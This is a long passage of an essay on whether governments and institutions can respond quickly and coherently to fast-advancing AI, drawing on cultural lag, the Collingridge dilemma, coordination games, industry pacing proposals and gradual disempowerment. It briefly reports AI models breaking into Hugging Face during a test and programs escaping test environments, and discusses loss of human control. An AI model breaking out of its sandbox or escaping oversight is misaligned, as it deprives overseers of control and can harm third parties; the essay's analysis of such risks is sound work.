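His claim can still become a proper prediction if it is given a list of institutions, a way to recognise a coherent reaction and a baseline for comparison. One version would be that by 18 July 2034 the governments of the United States, the European Union and China will almost never react coherently to a new problem with AI.

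Independent judges could list the serious AI incidents that at least one of these governments had officially acknowledged. For each incident, they would ask whether that government had put a binding measure into effect within two years, whether the measure addressed what had happened, and whether another measure had cancelled it out. The two-year deadline is arbitrary, but the judges would set it before they saw the results.

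The test would compare incidents from July 2030 to July 2032, whose deadlines all fall by Pedersen's date, with a baseline of incidents from 2024 to 2026. The prediction would have come true if governments had dealt coherently with fewer than one in ten of the later incidents, and failed if they had done at least as well as in the baseline period. Any result in between would count as a decline without a breakdown.

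If the baseline is already below one in ten, the test could not support Pedersen, because he predicts that governments will *lose* an ability, and they would hardly have had it in 2026.

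## Why slow institutions could be outrun, and what could prevent it

Pedersen's curve gives no good reason to expect institutions to fail in 2034. An older argument, which doesn't depend on a curve, is that institutions take years to respond to a new technology, so they will fall further and further behind if technology speeds up and they don't. Several authors have made this argument since 1922, using very different evidence.

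### Ogburn's half-century

The American sociologist William Ogburn introduced the idea of "cultural lag" in 1922. He distinguished material culture, such as machines and buildings, from "adaptive" culture, the customs, laws and policies by which people adjust to material conditions. He argued that material culture usually changes first, so for a time people live under rules suited to conditions that no longer exist.

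Ogburn's main example was compensation for accidents at work. When people worked with simple tools, accidents were rare, and it made sense for an injured worker to sue whoever was at fault. Machines and railways made accidents common, while the courts gave employers strong defences, such as the rule that a worker who took a job accepted its ordinary risks. Nobody had counted the early accidents, so he estimated them. About 3.5 million American men worked in industry, transport and trade in 1870. At the 1913 death rate of roughly one in a thousand a year, about 3,500 of them would have died that year. He concluded that the United States had needed compensation laws by some time between 1850 and 1870. Most industrial states had them by 1915, about half a century later.

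The starting date is a judgement about when the laws *should* have existed, but even a generous correction would leave a long delay. Fast technology doesn't explain the delay. Germany had similar machines and a compensation plan by 1884, so Americans could have copied it thirty years earlier than they did. Once the states began, 42 of the 48 passed laws within about a decade. Ogburn blamed obstacles such as legislatures that met only every two years, and having to get the whole society to approve a change that one class needed.

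He expected the lags to "pile up" if material culture kept changing faster, and thought people might eventually clear them all at once in a revolution. He offered this as a possibility and said his analysis was not accurate enough for a definite prediction.

### Toffler's future shock

Alvin Toffler applied the argument to human minds in *Future Shock* (1970). He used "future shock" to mean the stress and disorientation that people suffer when too much changes too quickly. He thought governments suffered from a collective form of it, "a breakdown of their decisional processes", which is close to what Pedersen predicts. He also quoted the British social scientist Geoffrey Vickers, who warned that change was accelerating while the rate at which people could respond was not, bringing society nearer to a threshold "beyond which control is lost".

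Toffler gave plenty of figures as evidence of the acceleration, but many were weak. One study found that electrical appliances launched in the United States before 1920 took an average of 34 years to reach peak production, while those launched between 1939 and 1959 took eight. The comparison exaggerates the change, because an appliance launched in 1959 could not have shown a lag of more than 11 years by the time Toffler's book appeared. Early vacuum cleaners also could not reach peak production until most homes had electricity.

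Other figures Toffler gave did not hold in later decades. He wrote that output in the rich countries was doubling about every fifteen years and that this time was shrinking. Growth slowed in the 1970s, and doubling times have since lengthened. He also expected the world's urban population to double within eleven years, but by United Nations estimates it took more than 25.

He cited laboratory experiments to show that people respond slowly. People who had to associate words under time pressure made errors like those of patients with schizophrenia, and reactions became slower as the number of choices grew. These results are weak evidence about institutions, which can divide a problem among thousands of people and give them months to work on it. His evidence on governments consisted mainly of programmes that had backfired but had not necessarily come too late. One urban renewal agency, for example,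 spent three billion dollars and reduced the supply of cheap housing.

### Too early or too late

Slow institutions could still cope if they started early enough, but Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, explained why this is difficult. People can prevent a technology's harm only if they know it will be harmful and can still change it. While a technology is new, they can usually change it but don't yet know whether it will be harmful. Edge's *The Collingridge Dilemma* quotes Collingridge's own summary: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is obvious, change has become expensive and slow.

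*Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that, in the meantime, people and institutions adjust their behaviour to the technology, and those who benefit from it support keeping it. For example, oil companies began selling leaded petrol in the 1920s, despite warnings from some doctors, and carmakers then built engines that relied on it. By the time governments acted in the 1970s, removing the lead required changes to both engines and refineries.

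Collingridge's argument implies that an institution that starts late will also take longer to respond, because it will find it harder to agree on a measure and carry it out. He supported the argument with case studies, which can show that vested interests, competition, long lead times and scale make mature technologies hard to change, but not how often this happens.

The dilemma is also less absolute than it sounds. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) questions its assumptions about time, knowledge and power. For example, some doctors already knew enough to object to leaded petrol in the 1920s, and governments still had enough power to remove it fifty years later. Collingridge himself recommended making decisions that are easy to reverse, because he doubted that anyone could become much better at prediction. An AI company can't reverse a decision to let everyone download a model,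 though it can withdraw one that runs only on its own computers.

### The pacing problem

Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011) present the legal version of the argument in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*. They call it the pacing problem, in which technology changes faster than the laws and bodies that govern it. A chapter of the book, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, describes how this leaves some problems under outdated rules and others under no meaningful rules at all.

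Marchant's evidence in that chapter is statistics on technology, examples of laws that were slow to change, and many quotations from experts who believe the law is falling behind. One of his best examples is the Delaney Clause of 1958, which banned any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. Legislators had assumed such substances were rare, but scientists soon found evidence that at least half of all chemicals could cause cancer in animals at very high doses. American regulators tried to exempt trivial risks, but the courts refused to let them, and Congress did not change the law until 1996.

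Those 38 years resemble Ogburn's half-century. The people in charge knew about the problem for decades, so the science had not moved too fast for them to follow. The Microsoft antitrust case is a better example of the pacing problem. In 2001 an appeals court complained that it was judging conduct from six years earlier, a span that "seems like an eternity in the computer industry".

Marchant also argues that the law is getting slower, because American agencies need more and more analysis to defend a new rule in court. He acknowledges that researchers disagree about the size and causes of this effect. He also does not think faster is always better. Courts had to rule on the safety of silicone breast implants before scientists had adequate data, and an early rule can commit an industry to an inferior technology.

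In the book's foreword, the philosopher Peter French warns that the lag will "grow exponentially" if people allow it to increase. None of this evidence shows exponential growth, but even a lag that doesn't grow can matter a great deal.

### How far things grow during a delay

None of these authors gives a formula for the effect of delay, but one follows from the definition of doubling time. It is an illustration, not a finding from their work. If an institution's response time is R, and the thing it regulates doubles every D, then by the time the measure takes effect that thing has grown by a factor of

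2^(R/D)

METR's "time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that AI completes on half its attempts. It doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In January 2026 METR estimated that the doubling time since 2024 was 89 days, while later estimates by Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute are close to four months. The table compares doubling times of seven and four months with a slower technology that doubles every two years.

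| Response time | Growth if D is 24 months | Growth if D is 7 months | Growth if D is 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.2 times | 1.8 times | 2.8 times |
| 12 months | 1.4 times | 3.3 times | 8 times |
| 24 months | 2 times | 11 times | 64 times |
| 48 months | 4 times | 116 times | 4,096 times |

Suppose that when a problem arises, AI can do tasks that take a person one hour, and that a rule takes effect two years later. If the length of tasks AI can do doubles every seven months, it will have reached 11 hours by then. If it doubles every four months, it will have reached 64 hours, or eight working days.

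These figures don't show how outdated the rule would be. METR mostly tests AI on well-defined software tasks, and a time horizon doesn't measure how many people use AI, how much harm it does or how hard it is to govern. For example, a law on chatbots for children doesn't become 64 times weaker because AI can write longer programs. METR also considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

The technology's growth multiplies across the four stages of a response: noticing, agreeing, deciding and carrying out. If each stage takes six months and D is four months, the technology grows 2.8 times in each stage and 64 times in all. Saving six months therefore helps equally at any stage, but the stages are slow for different reasons. Noticing depends on measurement and on what companies disclose, while agreeing depends on how far people's interests conflict. Deciding formally depends on calendars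 and procedures, and carrying out the decision takes staff and money. For American compensation laws, most of the half-century seems to have been spent reaching agreement.

In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling reassess Collingridge in light of newer concerns about accountability and public engagement. Consulting more people may well lead to a better policy, but it usually takes longer.

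If growth is exponential and R stays the same, the factor stays the same too. An institution whose picture is out of date by a factor of 11 today will be out of date by the same factor in twenty years. The absolute gap widens exponentially, but French's lag, measured in time, doesn't grow, and there is no particular date at which institutions break down. Officials who know the doubling time can allow for the growth by writing rules for systems 11 times as capable as today's. But if they assumed a doubling time of seven months and the true figure were four, their rules would fall short by a factor of six.

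As with Kurzweil's dates, a deadline can be calculated only once somebody chooses a threshold. Suppose a technology would become impossible to control at a thousand times its present level, which is about ten doublings away. If the doubling time D is four months, that leaves 40 months, so an institution that needs 24 months to respond must start within 16.

### Delay before a pole

Hyperbolic growth is different. If the time left to the pole is τ, the simple hyperbola has the value k/τ when the response begins and k/(τ − R) when the measure takes effect. Dividing the second by the first gives growth by a factor of

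τ / (τ − R)

For an institution with a response time of two years, this gives:

| Years to the pole when the response begins | Growth before the measure takes effect |
|---|---|
| 20 | 1.1 times |
| 10 | 1.25 times |
| 4 | 2 times |
| 3 | 3 times |
| 2.5 | 5 times |
| 2.1 | 21 times |
| 2 or less | the measure comes too late |

A response that takes time R must therefore begin more than R before the pole to take effect before it. If the pole falls on Pedersen's date of 18 July 2034, a government that takes two years to respond would have to start before 18 July 2032, and one that takes five years would have to start before 18 July 2029. Institutions would fail one after another, beginning with the slowest, and all of them would fail before the pole.

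This is probably the clearest version of the claim that a singularity would leave institutions unable to react. But it requires growth to remain hyperbolic until the time left is about equal to R. The history of world population gives little reason to expect this, since its growth stopped being hyperbolic more than sixty years before von Foerster's date.

An institution could keep up with hyperbolic growth if its response time, R, shrank in proportion to the time left, τ. If R were always half of τ, the growing quantity would double during each response. A year before the pole, the institution would have to react within six months, which is difficult but possible, and a week before, it would have to react within three and a half days.

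### If adoption is slower than invention

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that AI's ability is the right thing to measure. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products and adopting them. Adoption can happen only as fast as people and organisations change how they work, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect the main economic effects of AI to take decades. They compare AI to electricity, which took about forty years to make factories much more productive because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the flow of work.

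On this view, D should be the doubling time of AI's use. If use doubles every two years, it doubles only once while a government takes two years to respond, and governments have coped with that before. This is a good answer to fears about jobs, schools and the economy as a whole.

Slow adoption is less reassuring about harms that need only one user, or none. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July during a test, without any customer having to adopt them. Narayanan and Kapoor put much of their trust in defences and general resilience, such as using AI to find security flaws before attackers do. But organisations have to adopt defences too, and if they are as slow as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, an attacker who needs nobody's permission has the advantage.

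### If institutions write the rules in advance

An institution can also agree beforehand on what it will do if some condition occurs. It then only has to notice the condition and carry out the plan. In the example with four stages of six months each, this reduces the response time from 24 months to 12, and the growth during that time from 64-fold to eightfold. Toffler distinguished "programmed" decisions, which are routine and take little thought, from decisions about new situations, which take a lot. Agreeing on a rule in advance turns a decision about a new situation into a programmed one.

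Choosing the right trigger years ahead is difficult, which is Collingridge's dilemma again. The Delaney Clause went wrong because its trigger, a positive cancer test, turned out to be a poor sign of danger. In 1990 Congress gave American states stricter duties the further their air exceeded the ozone standard of the time. The same law required regulators to review that standard every five years. When they changed it in 1997, the duties no longer made sense, and extensive litigation followed. A rule for AI that took effect at a time horizon of 100 hours would already depend on a measurement that METR doesn't trust.

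Regular reviews can correct a bad trigger. Marchant also suggests sunset clauses, which end a law on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. California reviewed its 1990 requirement for zero-emission vehicles every two years. The reviews let the state adjust to what manufacturers could build, but they also led to repeated delays, uncertainty and strategic behaviour. Something that doubles every four months would double six times between two-yearly reviews.

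### If AI helps to govern

Toffler described a plan for a computer assistant named OLIVER that would make minor choices for its owner to ease "decision overload." Enthusiasts imagined that OLIVERs might one day hold committee meetings without their owners. Officials can already use AI to sort thousands of public comments, compare drafts and look for signs of a new problem.

Even a partial improvement would help a great deal, because the response time, R, is in the exponent. Halving it reduces the growth before the response to its square root, so 64-fold growth becomes eightfold.

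AI can speed up paperwork much more easily than agreement. Even if a program could have summarised the arguments for workers' compensation laws in a minute in 1900, employers would still have objected to paying. Regulated companies can also use AI to send agencies more comments and legal challenges. Some delays are deliberate, since notice periods and appeals protect people from hasty or unfair decisions. AI therefore seems likely to save the most time in noticing problems and carrying out decisions.

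### If someone slows the technology

The formula depends only on the ratio of the response time (R) to the doubling time (D), so raising the doubling time from four months to eight has the same effect as halving the response time. Toffler proposed controlling the spread of technology while leaving research free. He wanted a public body to assess major innovations before their release. It could obtain an injunction to delay those with the largest effects until people had finished studying and discussing them.

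Marchant thinks history makes a slowdown very unlikely, especially for technologies with economic or military value, and competition between states and firms makes one even harder to achieve. That may be true of whole fields, but it is too pessimistic about particular products. Regulators routinely keep new medicines and airliners out of use until they have approved them, so a slow regulator delays the technology. Technology can outrun a slow regulator when companies may release a product until somebody forbids it, as with most software.

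Requiring approval before release has drawbacks, most obviously for patients waiting for a useful drug. It also does little about an AI system that causes harm during development, before its maker has applied for approval.

### A century within a decade

All these remedies take time to put in place, and William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that there may be very little of it. They think AI that can do research could produce a century of technological progress within a decade. To illustrate this, they imagine the events of the past hundred years happening ten times as fast, while people still think and decide at the usual speed. The 13-day Cuban missile crisis would then last 31 hours. Ogburn's half-century of industrial accidents would fit into five years, and a government that needed ten years to respond would be responding after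 a century's worth of change.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that AI could help people make these decisions, but don't think people can leave everything to it. People may face some choices before AI can give good enough advice, and early choices, such as who controls the most powerful systems, could be very hard to undo. They therefore want governments and others to prepare now, partly by developing AI tools for collective decisions.

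MacAskill and Moorhouse expect research effort to grow enormously once AI supplies most of it. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree mainly because they think more of the progress has to happen at human speed, since much useful knowledge comes from trying things out in real organisations, which extra computing cannot speed up much. Anthropic's experience so far gives more support to the slower view. Claude leads a quarter of the company's research, but Anthropic has still reported no sustained doubling of its overall pace. That could change if AI takes over the remaining steps.

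Steps that run at human speed also give institutions time. If a drug needs a three-year trial, the regulator has three years to think about it, and new drugs can't arrive ten times as fast unless somebody decides to shorten or skip the trials. Software and cyberattacks involve far fewer such steps, so the compressed decade is most plausible there.

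## Why many institutions might fail to act together

Institutions could all react to AI in time and still achieve little, because one institution's measures can cancel out another's. For example, a country might restrain its own AI companies, and their customers might then move to companies abroad.

### When both sides would rather stop

Vinge argued in 1993 that if a singularity is possible, competition will bring it about. He thought even governments "in deadly fear of it" would continue developing the technology, because advances in automation bring such large economic, military or even artistic advantages that banning them "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He also expected competition to undermine safety rules built into the machines, because rules strict enough to work would make a machine less capable, and people would choose to develop the more dangerous versions.

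An invented example shows when this argument works. Two rivals, A and B, each choose whether to slow down or continue. A rival gains 3 points by getting ahead of the other and loses 3 by falling behind. If either continues, both also lose points because of the danger, 2 each in one version of the example and 5 each in the other.

| Choices | Points for A and B if danger costs 2 | Points for A and B if danger costs 5 |
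|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| A continues, B slows down | 1, −5 | −2, −8 |
| A slows down, B continues | −5, 1 | −8, −2 |
| Both continue | −2, −2 | −5, −5 |

When the danger costs 2 points, A does better by continuing, whether or not B slows down. If B slows down, A gets 1 point by continuing and 0 by slowing down. If B continues, A loses 2 points by continuing and 5 by slowing down. B reasons the same way, so both continue and lose 2 points each, although both would prefer to slow down together and lose nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the position of the American AI companies in the same terms.

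Greater fear of the danger changes the result. If the danger costs 5 points, A still does better by continuing if B continues, but does better by slowing down if B slows down. Both sides continuing and both slowing down are then stable outcomes, and which one happens depends on what each side expects of the other. A should slow down if it thinks B is more than 3/5 likely to do the same, where 3/5 is the value of the lead divided by the cost of the danger. If the danger costs 30 points, that threshold falls to 10%.

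So Vinge was right that frightened governments might carry on, but he had no good reason to think they always would. They would carry on if each believed the others would, which would make the belief true. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, describes the sociologist Robert Merton's classic case of a sound bank that fails because its customers expect it to and withdraw their money. Trust is also harder in larger groups. If A has ten rivals and each independently has a 95% chance of slowing down, the chance that all ten slow down is only about 60%.

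Verification helps even when the danger subtracts only 2 points. Suppose B can see that A hasn't stopped, and immediately resumes its own work. A then gains no lead by cheating and loses 2 points, whereas it would have lost nothing by keeping the agreement. B can even respond a little late, because A benefits from cheating only if it keeps more than two-thirds of the lead. But verification doesn't help with a government that sees no danger, because that government has no reason to want a joint slowdown.

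Arms control offers some evidence that rival states can act together and some that they can't. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons, but the treaty provided for no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let each country station inspectors at a missile plant in the other, and the two destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles. That treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew, accusing Russia of cheating. Missiles are easier to count than improvements in software, so an agreement on AI would probably have to rely on monitoring data centres and the employees of AI companies.

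### Two proposals to slow down together

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* includes the full text. The signatories write that AI research may soon run largely by itself, and that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of the whole industry. They want these tools, including the verification in the example, to be ready before anyone needs them, but they don't ask anyone to slow down yet.

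Mowshowitz cites a count in which the letter's signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff. The letter is therefore better evidence of what senior scientists think than of what employees in general think, though people who didn't sign may have agreed with it.

In September the lawmakers behind three American state laws on AI safety wrote to the companies, calling on them to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing" framework at once (New York State Assembly, 2026). Five weeks earlier, employees had asked the government to organise a slowdown. Each group had good reason to ask someone else to act, since no state legislature can bind a company in China, and rivals who agree among themselves to hold back a product may be breaking competition law. Geoff Penington of OpenAI, one of the employees who signed the earlier request, mentions this antitrust problem.

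*We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), sets out a fuller plan. Each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, much as supervisors work inside some banks. AI companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the speed of development, with help from governments where the law prevents such agreements. Democratic governments would then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei argues that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models of the time were too weak to learn from. Researchers can now study how AI goes wrong in practice, so he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

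Anthropic has committed to admitting the evaluators without waiting for its rivals. A company willing to do this might still be unwilling to slow down alone, because slowing down would reduce its lead much more than admitting evaluators would.

China is the hardest part of the plan. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei would not let a slowdown help China overtake the United States, and that he supports restricting sales of advanced chips to China. Unlike the two rivals in the example, real rivals don't start level, so if everyone slows down equally, the follower has to accept staying behind. Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, which called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance. Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that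 "whoever wins AI wins". Two governments could both prefer an agreed slowdown to a race and still fail to agree on the terms.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) calls a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He proposes legislation, including speed limits to prevent AI from taking over its own improvement completely. He also thinks competition can promote safety. When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which he says then become much more interested in the practice. This could give companies a reason to be cautious, because caution would attract talented staff. But his evidence is his own recruiting experience, and he admits that the strategy works best for a leading company, whose progress also speeds up everyone else. Anthropic would benefit if its rivals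 had to follow rules it already meets, so outsiders have good reason to want the details checked independently.

### When the fastest body decides

Even within one country, the institutions that must act together work at different speeds. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares politics to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello to another tree. The comparison implies that politics is uniformly slow. Two social theorists had earlier considered what happens when some parts of a society can speed up and others can't.

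In *Social Acceleration* (2005), the German sociologist Hartmut Rosa describes a cycle in which faster technology changes how people live and work, these changes leave them feeling short of time, and they then want technology that saves time. Democratic politics has trouble keeping up because citizens and parties need time to work out what they want and reach a compromise. They need more time as society becomes more varied, but the conditions they are discussing change sooner. Rosa expects decisions to shift from parliaments to ministers, courts, companies and markets, which can settle matters without general agreement.

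In *Liberal Democracy and the Social Acceleration of Time* (2004), the American political theorist William Scheuerman writes that the thinkers who developed the separation of powers associated each branch with the past, present or future. Legislators deliberate slowly and write general rules for the future, judges rule on what has already happened, and the executive deals with the present. A general rule is useful only if the future resembles what legislators expected. When conditions change quickly, he argues, legislators tend to write vaguer laws and leave the details to the executive, or give it emergency powers.

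The American bank rescue of 2008 fits this account fairly well. On 20 September the Treasury asked Congress for $700 billion to buy bad mortgage assets. The House of Representatives rejected a bill nine days later, and Congress passed a revised one on 3 October. Within two weeks the Treasury announced that it would use much of the money to buy shares in the banks instead. Congress had kept up with the crisis by giving the Treasury wide discretion. But it had also passed a very large and unpopular law in about a fortnight. Legislatures are slow mainly when their members disagree or don't think a problem is urgent. Executives have also grown stronger because of wars and the growth of modern government, so speed explains only part of the change.

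A shift of power to faster bodies could produce prompt decisions that don't last. A president can sign an order in a day and revoke a predecessor's just as quickly. The American executive order on AI of October 2023 lasted less than fifteen months. A company deciding whether to spend five years building a safety department can't rely on rules like that. Faster bodies also tend to have narrower duties. A trade ministry and a security agency could each be doing its job when, in the same month, one promoted the export of AI chips and the other restricted it.

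One remedy is to let the executive act at once but require the legislature's approval afterwards. In Italy, a government decree with the force of law lapses unless parliament approves it within 60 days. The rule is meant to allow both speed and deliberation, but Italian governments have used decrees so often that parliament spends much of its time approving them, and an emergency procedure has become an ordinary way of making law.

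### When people don't share the same facts

Governments that wanted to cooperate would still have to agree on what was happening. The *International AI Safety Report*, which about a hundred experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early, on limited evidence, may adopt measures that prove useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, the harm may occur before they are ready. Collingridge's dilemma is similar, but he was mainly concerned with how hard it becomes to change a technology once people depend on it.

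Either choice can be reasonable for one government. But if governments choose differently, development can move from the countries that act to the countries that wait. Suppose a measure costs 1 unit and would prevent a harm costing 20. The measure is worth taking if the harm is more than 5% likely, so an official who puts the chance at 2% will wait and one who puts it at 20% will act. Both figures come from the lower of two ranges that the AI researcher Nate Soares, quoted by Mowshowitz, gives for expert opinion on whether AI will destroy civilisation. The higher range starts at 90%. If the harm would cost 1,000 units, the threshold falls to 0.1% and both officials should act. Disagreement about probabilities therefore matters less if people agree that the harm would be enormous and that preventing it would cost little.

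Some of the disagreement could shrink as evidence comes in. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks opposing views of AI down into chains of reasoning. One chain starts from the claim that AI is unreliable at complex, new or physically difficult tasks, and concludes that skilled people will still have to check its work. Anyone can test that starting claim as AI improves. Another starts from the claim that continued development will produce ever more dangerous systems, and concludes that large clusters of AI chips should be shut down. This claim is much harder to test because the clearest confirmation would be a disaster, so the evidence dilemma is worst for claims of this kind.

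People can hide a disagreement by choosing words that suit everyone. Soares complains that "address emerging risks", a phrase in the employees' letter, could refer to programs escaping from test environments or to the end of humanity. Mowshowitz agrees that the wording is deliberately ambiguous and defends it as the way to get so many signatures. He is probably right, and people can prepare for a danger without sharing a view of it. But they would need to agree more closely to decide whether to slow down, and by how much.

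Governments also know less than the companies they oversee. In April 2026 Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Mythos model could find security flaws that had gone unnoticed in common software for almost twenty years. Axios reports that the news pushed the Trump administration into the unfamiliar role of industry gatekeeper. A government that relies on such disclosures learns about a danger when a company decides to reveal it. Jason Wolfe, another OpenAI employee who signed the letter, thinks the public and policymakers can't make democratic decisions about the pace of AI without better information.

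Embedded evaluators could reduce this gap, because they would see how companies train their models and could report incidents themselves. But the comparison with banking is less encouraging than Amodei suggests. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 outstanding warnings from its supervisors, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. The supervisors had seen many of the problems but had not made the bank fix them. Evaluators would need someone outside the company who was required to act on their findings.

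### When institutions stop needing people

Competition, differences in speed and disagreement about the facts all make institutions work badly. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) instead describes institutions that work very well but stop serving people.

"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because people control them deliberately, through votes and purchases, and partly because they can't run without people. Companies need workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI does most of this work more cheaply, people lose the influence that came from being needed. This can happen without anyone planning it, because each employer or ministry that replaces people may be making a decision that is sensible on its own.

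Rentier states live on income from a resource such as oil, so they depend less on their citizens' taxes and have less reason to listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that a government living on taxes from AI companies might be in a similar position. They also expect losses of human influence in one area to reinforce losses in others. For example, companies that no longer need workers could use their wealth to lobby for laws that favour automation, while AI-made culture could persuade people that handing decisions to AI is natural.

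Disempowerment can be relative or absolute. In the relative case, people's share of power and wealth shrinks, although they may still be getting richer. If world output grew tenfold and people's share of it fell from 100% to 20%, they would have twice as much as before, but if their share fell to 5%, they would have only half of what they started with. In the absolute case, they might eventually be unable to pay for food or other basic needs.

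The kind of breakdown Pedersen predicts would be easy to notice, because laws would arrive late or contradict each other. Under gradual disempowerment, a government might react coherently and promptly to every problem even though people had lost the ability to make collective decisions about machines. Anyone testing Pedersen's claim therefore has to ask both whether institutions make decisions well and who can change those decisions.

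*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines disempowerment as permanent only if people lose their influence over important goals and decisions and have no realistic way of getting it back. Handing over work does not by itself amount to disempowerment. For example, people already leave most flying to autopilots, but they still control aviation because they can change the rules or ground the aircraft.

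The AI researcher Tom Davidson raises the most detailed objections in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He accepts that wages could disappear, but points out that people would still own the companies and machines. If AI systems earned money, governments could tax it. He therefore expects power to concentrate in the hands of a few owners and officials, who would have no reason to give it up. They could ask honest AI advisers what was about to happen to them. They would also deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier than in a single prisoner's dilemma. He guesses that a world in which AI does what its makers want and *everyone* still loses power is ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals.

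However, ownership doesn't always bring control. British officials collect taxes in the King's name, but he has almost no say in how the government spends them. This example shows that someone can keep formal power after losing real control. It gives less support to the idea that the loss would go unnoticed, because British kings lost their power largely through civil war, revolution and the threat of more.

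Davidson is persuasive about the people at the top but much less reassuring about everyone else. Someone without shares or a job would have little influence whether a few billionaires held the power or nobody did, and he agrees that this is a serious risk. He also thinks that handing decisions to AI could be good if it reliably served human interests, since people are often selfish and incompetent. That might well produce better decisions, but people would need to keep some way of telling whether the AI still served human interests.

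Jedlička objects instead that the theory leaves out conflict. In his reading, Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that limits it, so in their account society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. He expects people to organise and resist, as they have with earlier technologies. Resistance would have to come early, because a strike has little force once an employer can do without the strikers. He argues that it may come early, since people react to what they expect as well as to what has happened. He calls the resulting upheaval a "social singularity", a sudden break in society caused by the approach of powerful machines, whether or not they arrive.

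Davidson thinks a slow process would give people time to understand it and respond, which is plausible as long as they can see it happening. Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to measure how much influence people still have over the economy, culture and government, and to strengthen it before it is gone. Some of the figures already exist. In rich countries, personal income tax and social-security contributions, which come mostly from people's work, supply about half of all tax revenue. A steady fall in that share would be an early sign that a government was becoming less dependent on its workers.

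## How quickly and consistently institutions have reacted

Governments and companies have now reacted to AI often enough that their record can be used to check the arguments about delay and conflict. The cases can be compared by how long it took someone with the power to act to notice the problem, make a first decision, adopt a binding rule and become able to enforce it, and by whether other bodies supported or canceled the measure.

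The baseline comes from two older cases, one in which a single regulator dealt with machines that moved faster than people could follow, and another in which dozens of governments had to agree about a danger that nobody had yet seen.

### The flash crash of 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points, or 9%, and shares in a few large companies sold for a cent. Much of the trading was automatic, and most people had no time to work out what was happening.

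The first effective reaction was also automatic. At 2:45 p.m. a safeguard that the Chicago Mercantile Exchange had programmed beforehand stopped trading in the main share-index future for five seconds, and prices steadied soon after trading resumed. That evening, the stock exchanges decided to cancel more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from those just before the crash.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, approved a rule on 10 June, 35 days after the crash. If a share in the S&P 500 index moved by 10% within five minutes, every exchange had to stop trading it for five minutes. The first such "circuit breaker" went off on 16 June. The SEC later extended the rule to more shares, and from 2013 replaced it with limits on how far a price can move.

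Several things made this easy. Exchanges had used market-wide circuit breakers since the crash of October 1987, so the idea was not new. The existing breakers required a fall of at least 10% and did not go off. The SEC had authority over every stock exchange, and the exchanges wanted a rule too.

Finding out what had happened took much longer. The SEC and the futures regulator published their joint explanation on 30 September, almost five months after the crash. In April 2015, American prosecutors announced charges against a London trader accused of contributing to it. It was 2020 before firms began sending their records to a single database of all trades, which would have made the crash far easier to reconstruct.

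The SEC therefore acted before it understood the cause, and its rules had faults. On 24 August 2015, the newer version stopped trading almost 1,300 times, which made some funds harder to price. But the SEC had a rule in place within weeks and could correct it later. This is probably the best example of a slow institution coping with something very fast. The SEC managed by letting machines apply a rule that people had chosen in advance.

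### The ozone layer

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in *Nature* that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which protects life from ultraviolet light. They had a theory and laboratory measurements, but nobody had yet observed the ozone layer thinning.

Oregon passed a ban on CFC spray cans a year later. The federal government banned most of them in 1978, and Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps. Most other countries did less, and other uses of CFCs kept growing, so by the mid-1980s world production was back to roughly its 1974 level. Governments signed a framework treaty in Vienna in March 1985 that set no limits on CFCs.

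Two months later, three British scientists reported that the spring ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, 13 years after the hypothesis but only 28 months after that report. They signed before scientists had firmly established that CFCs caused the ozone hole.

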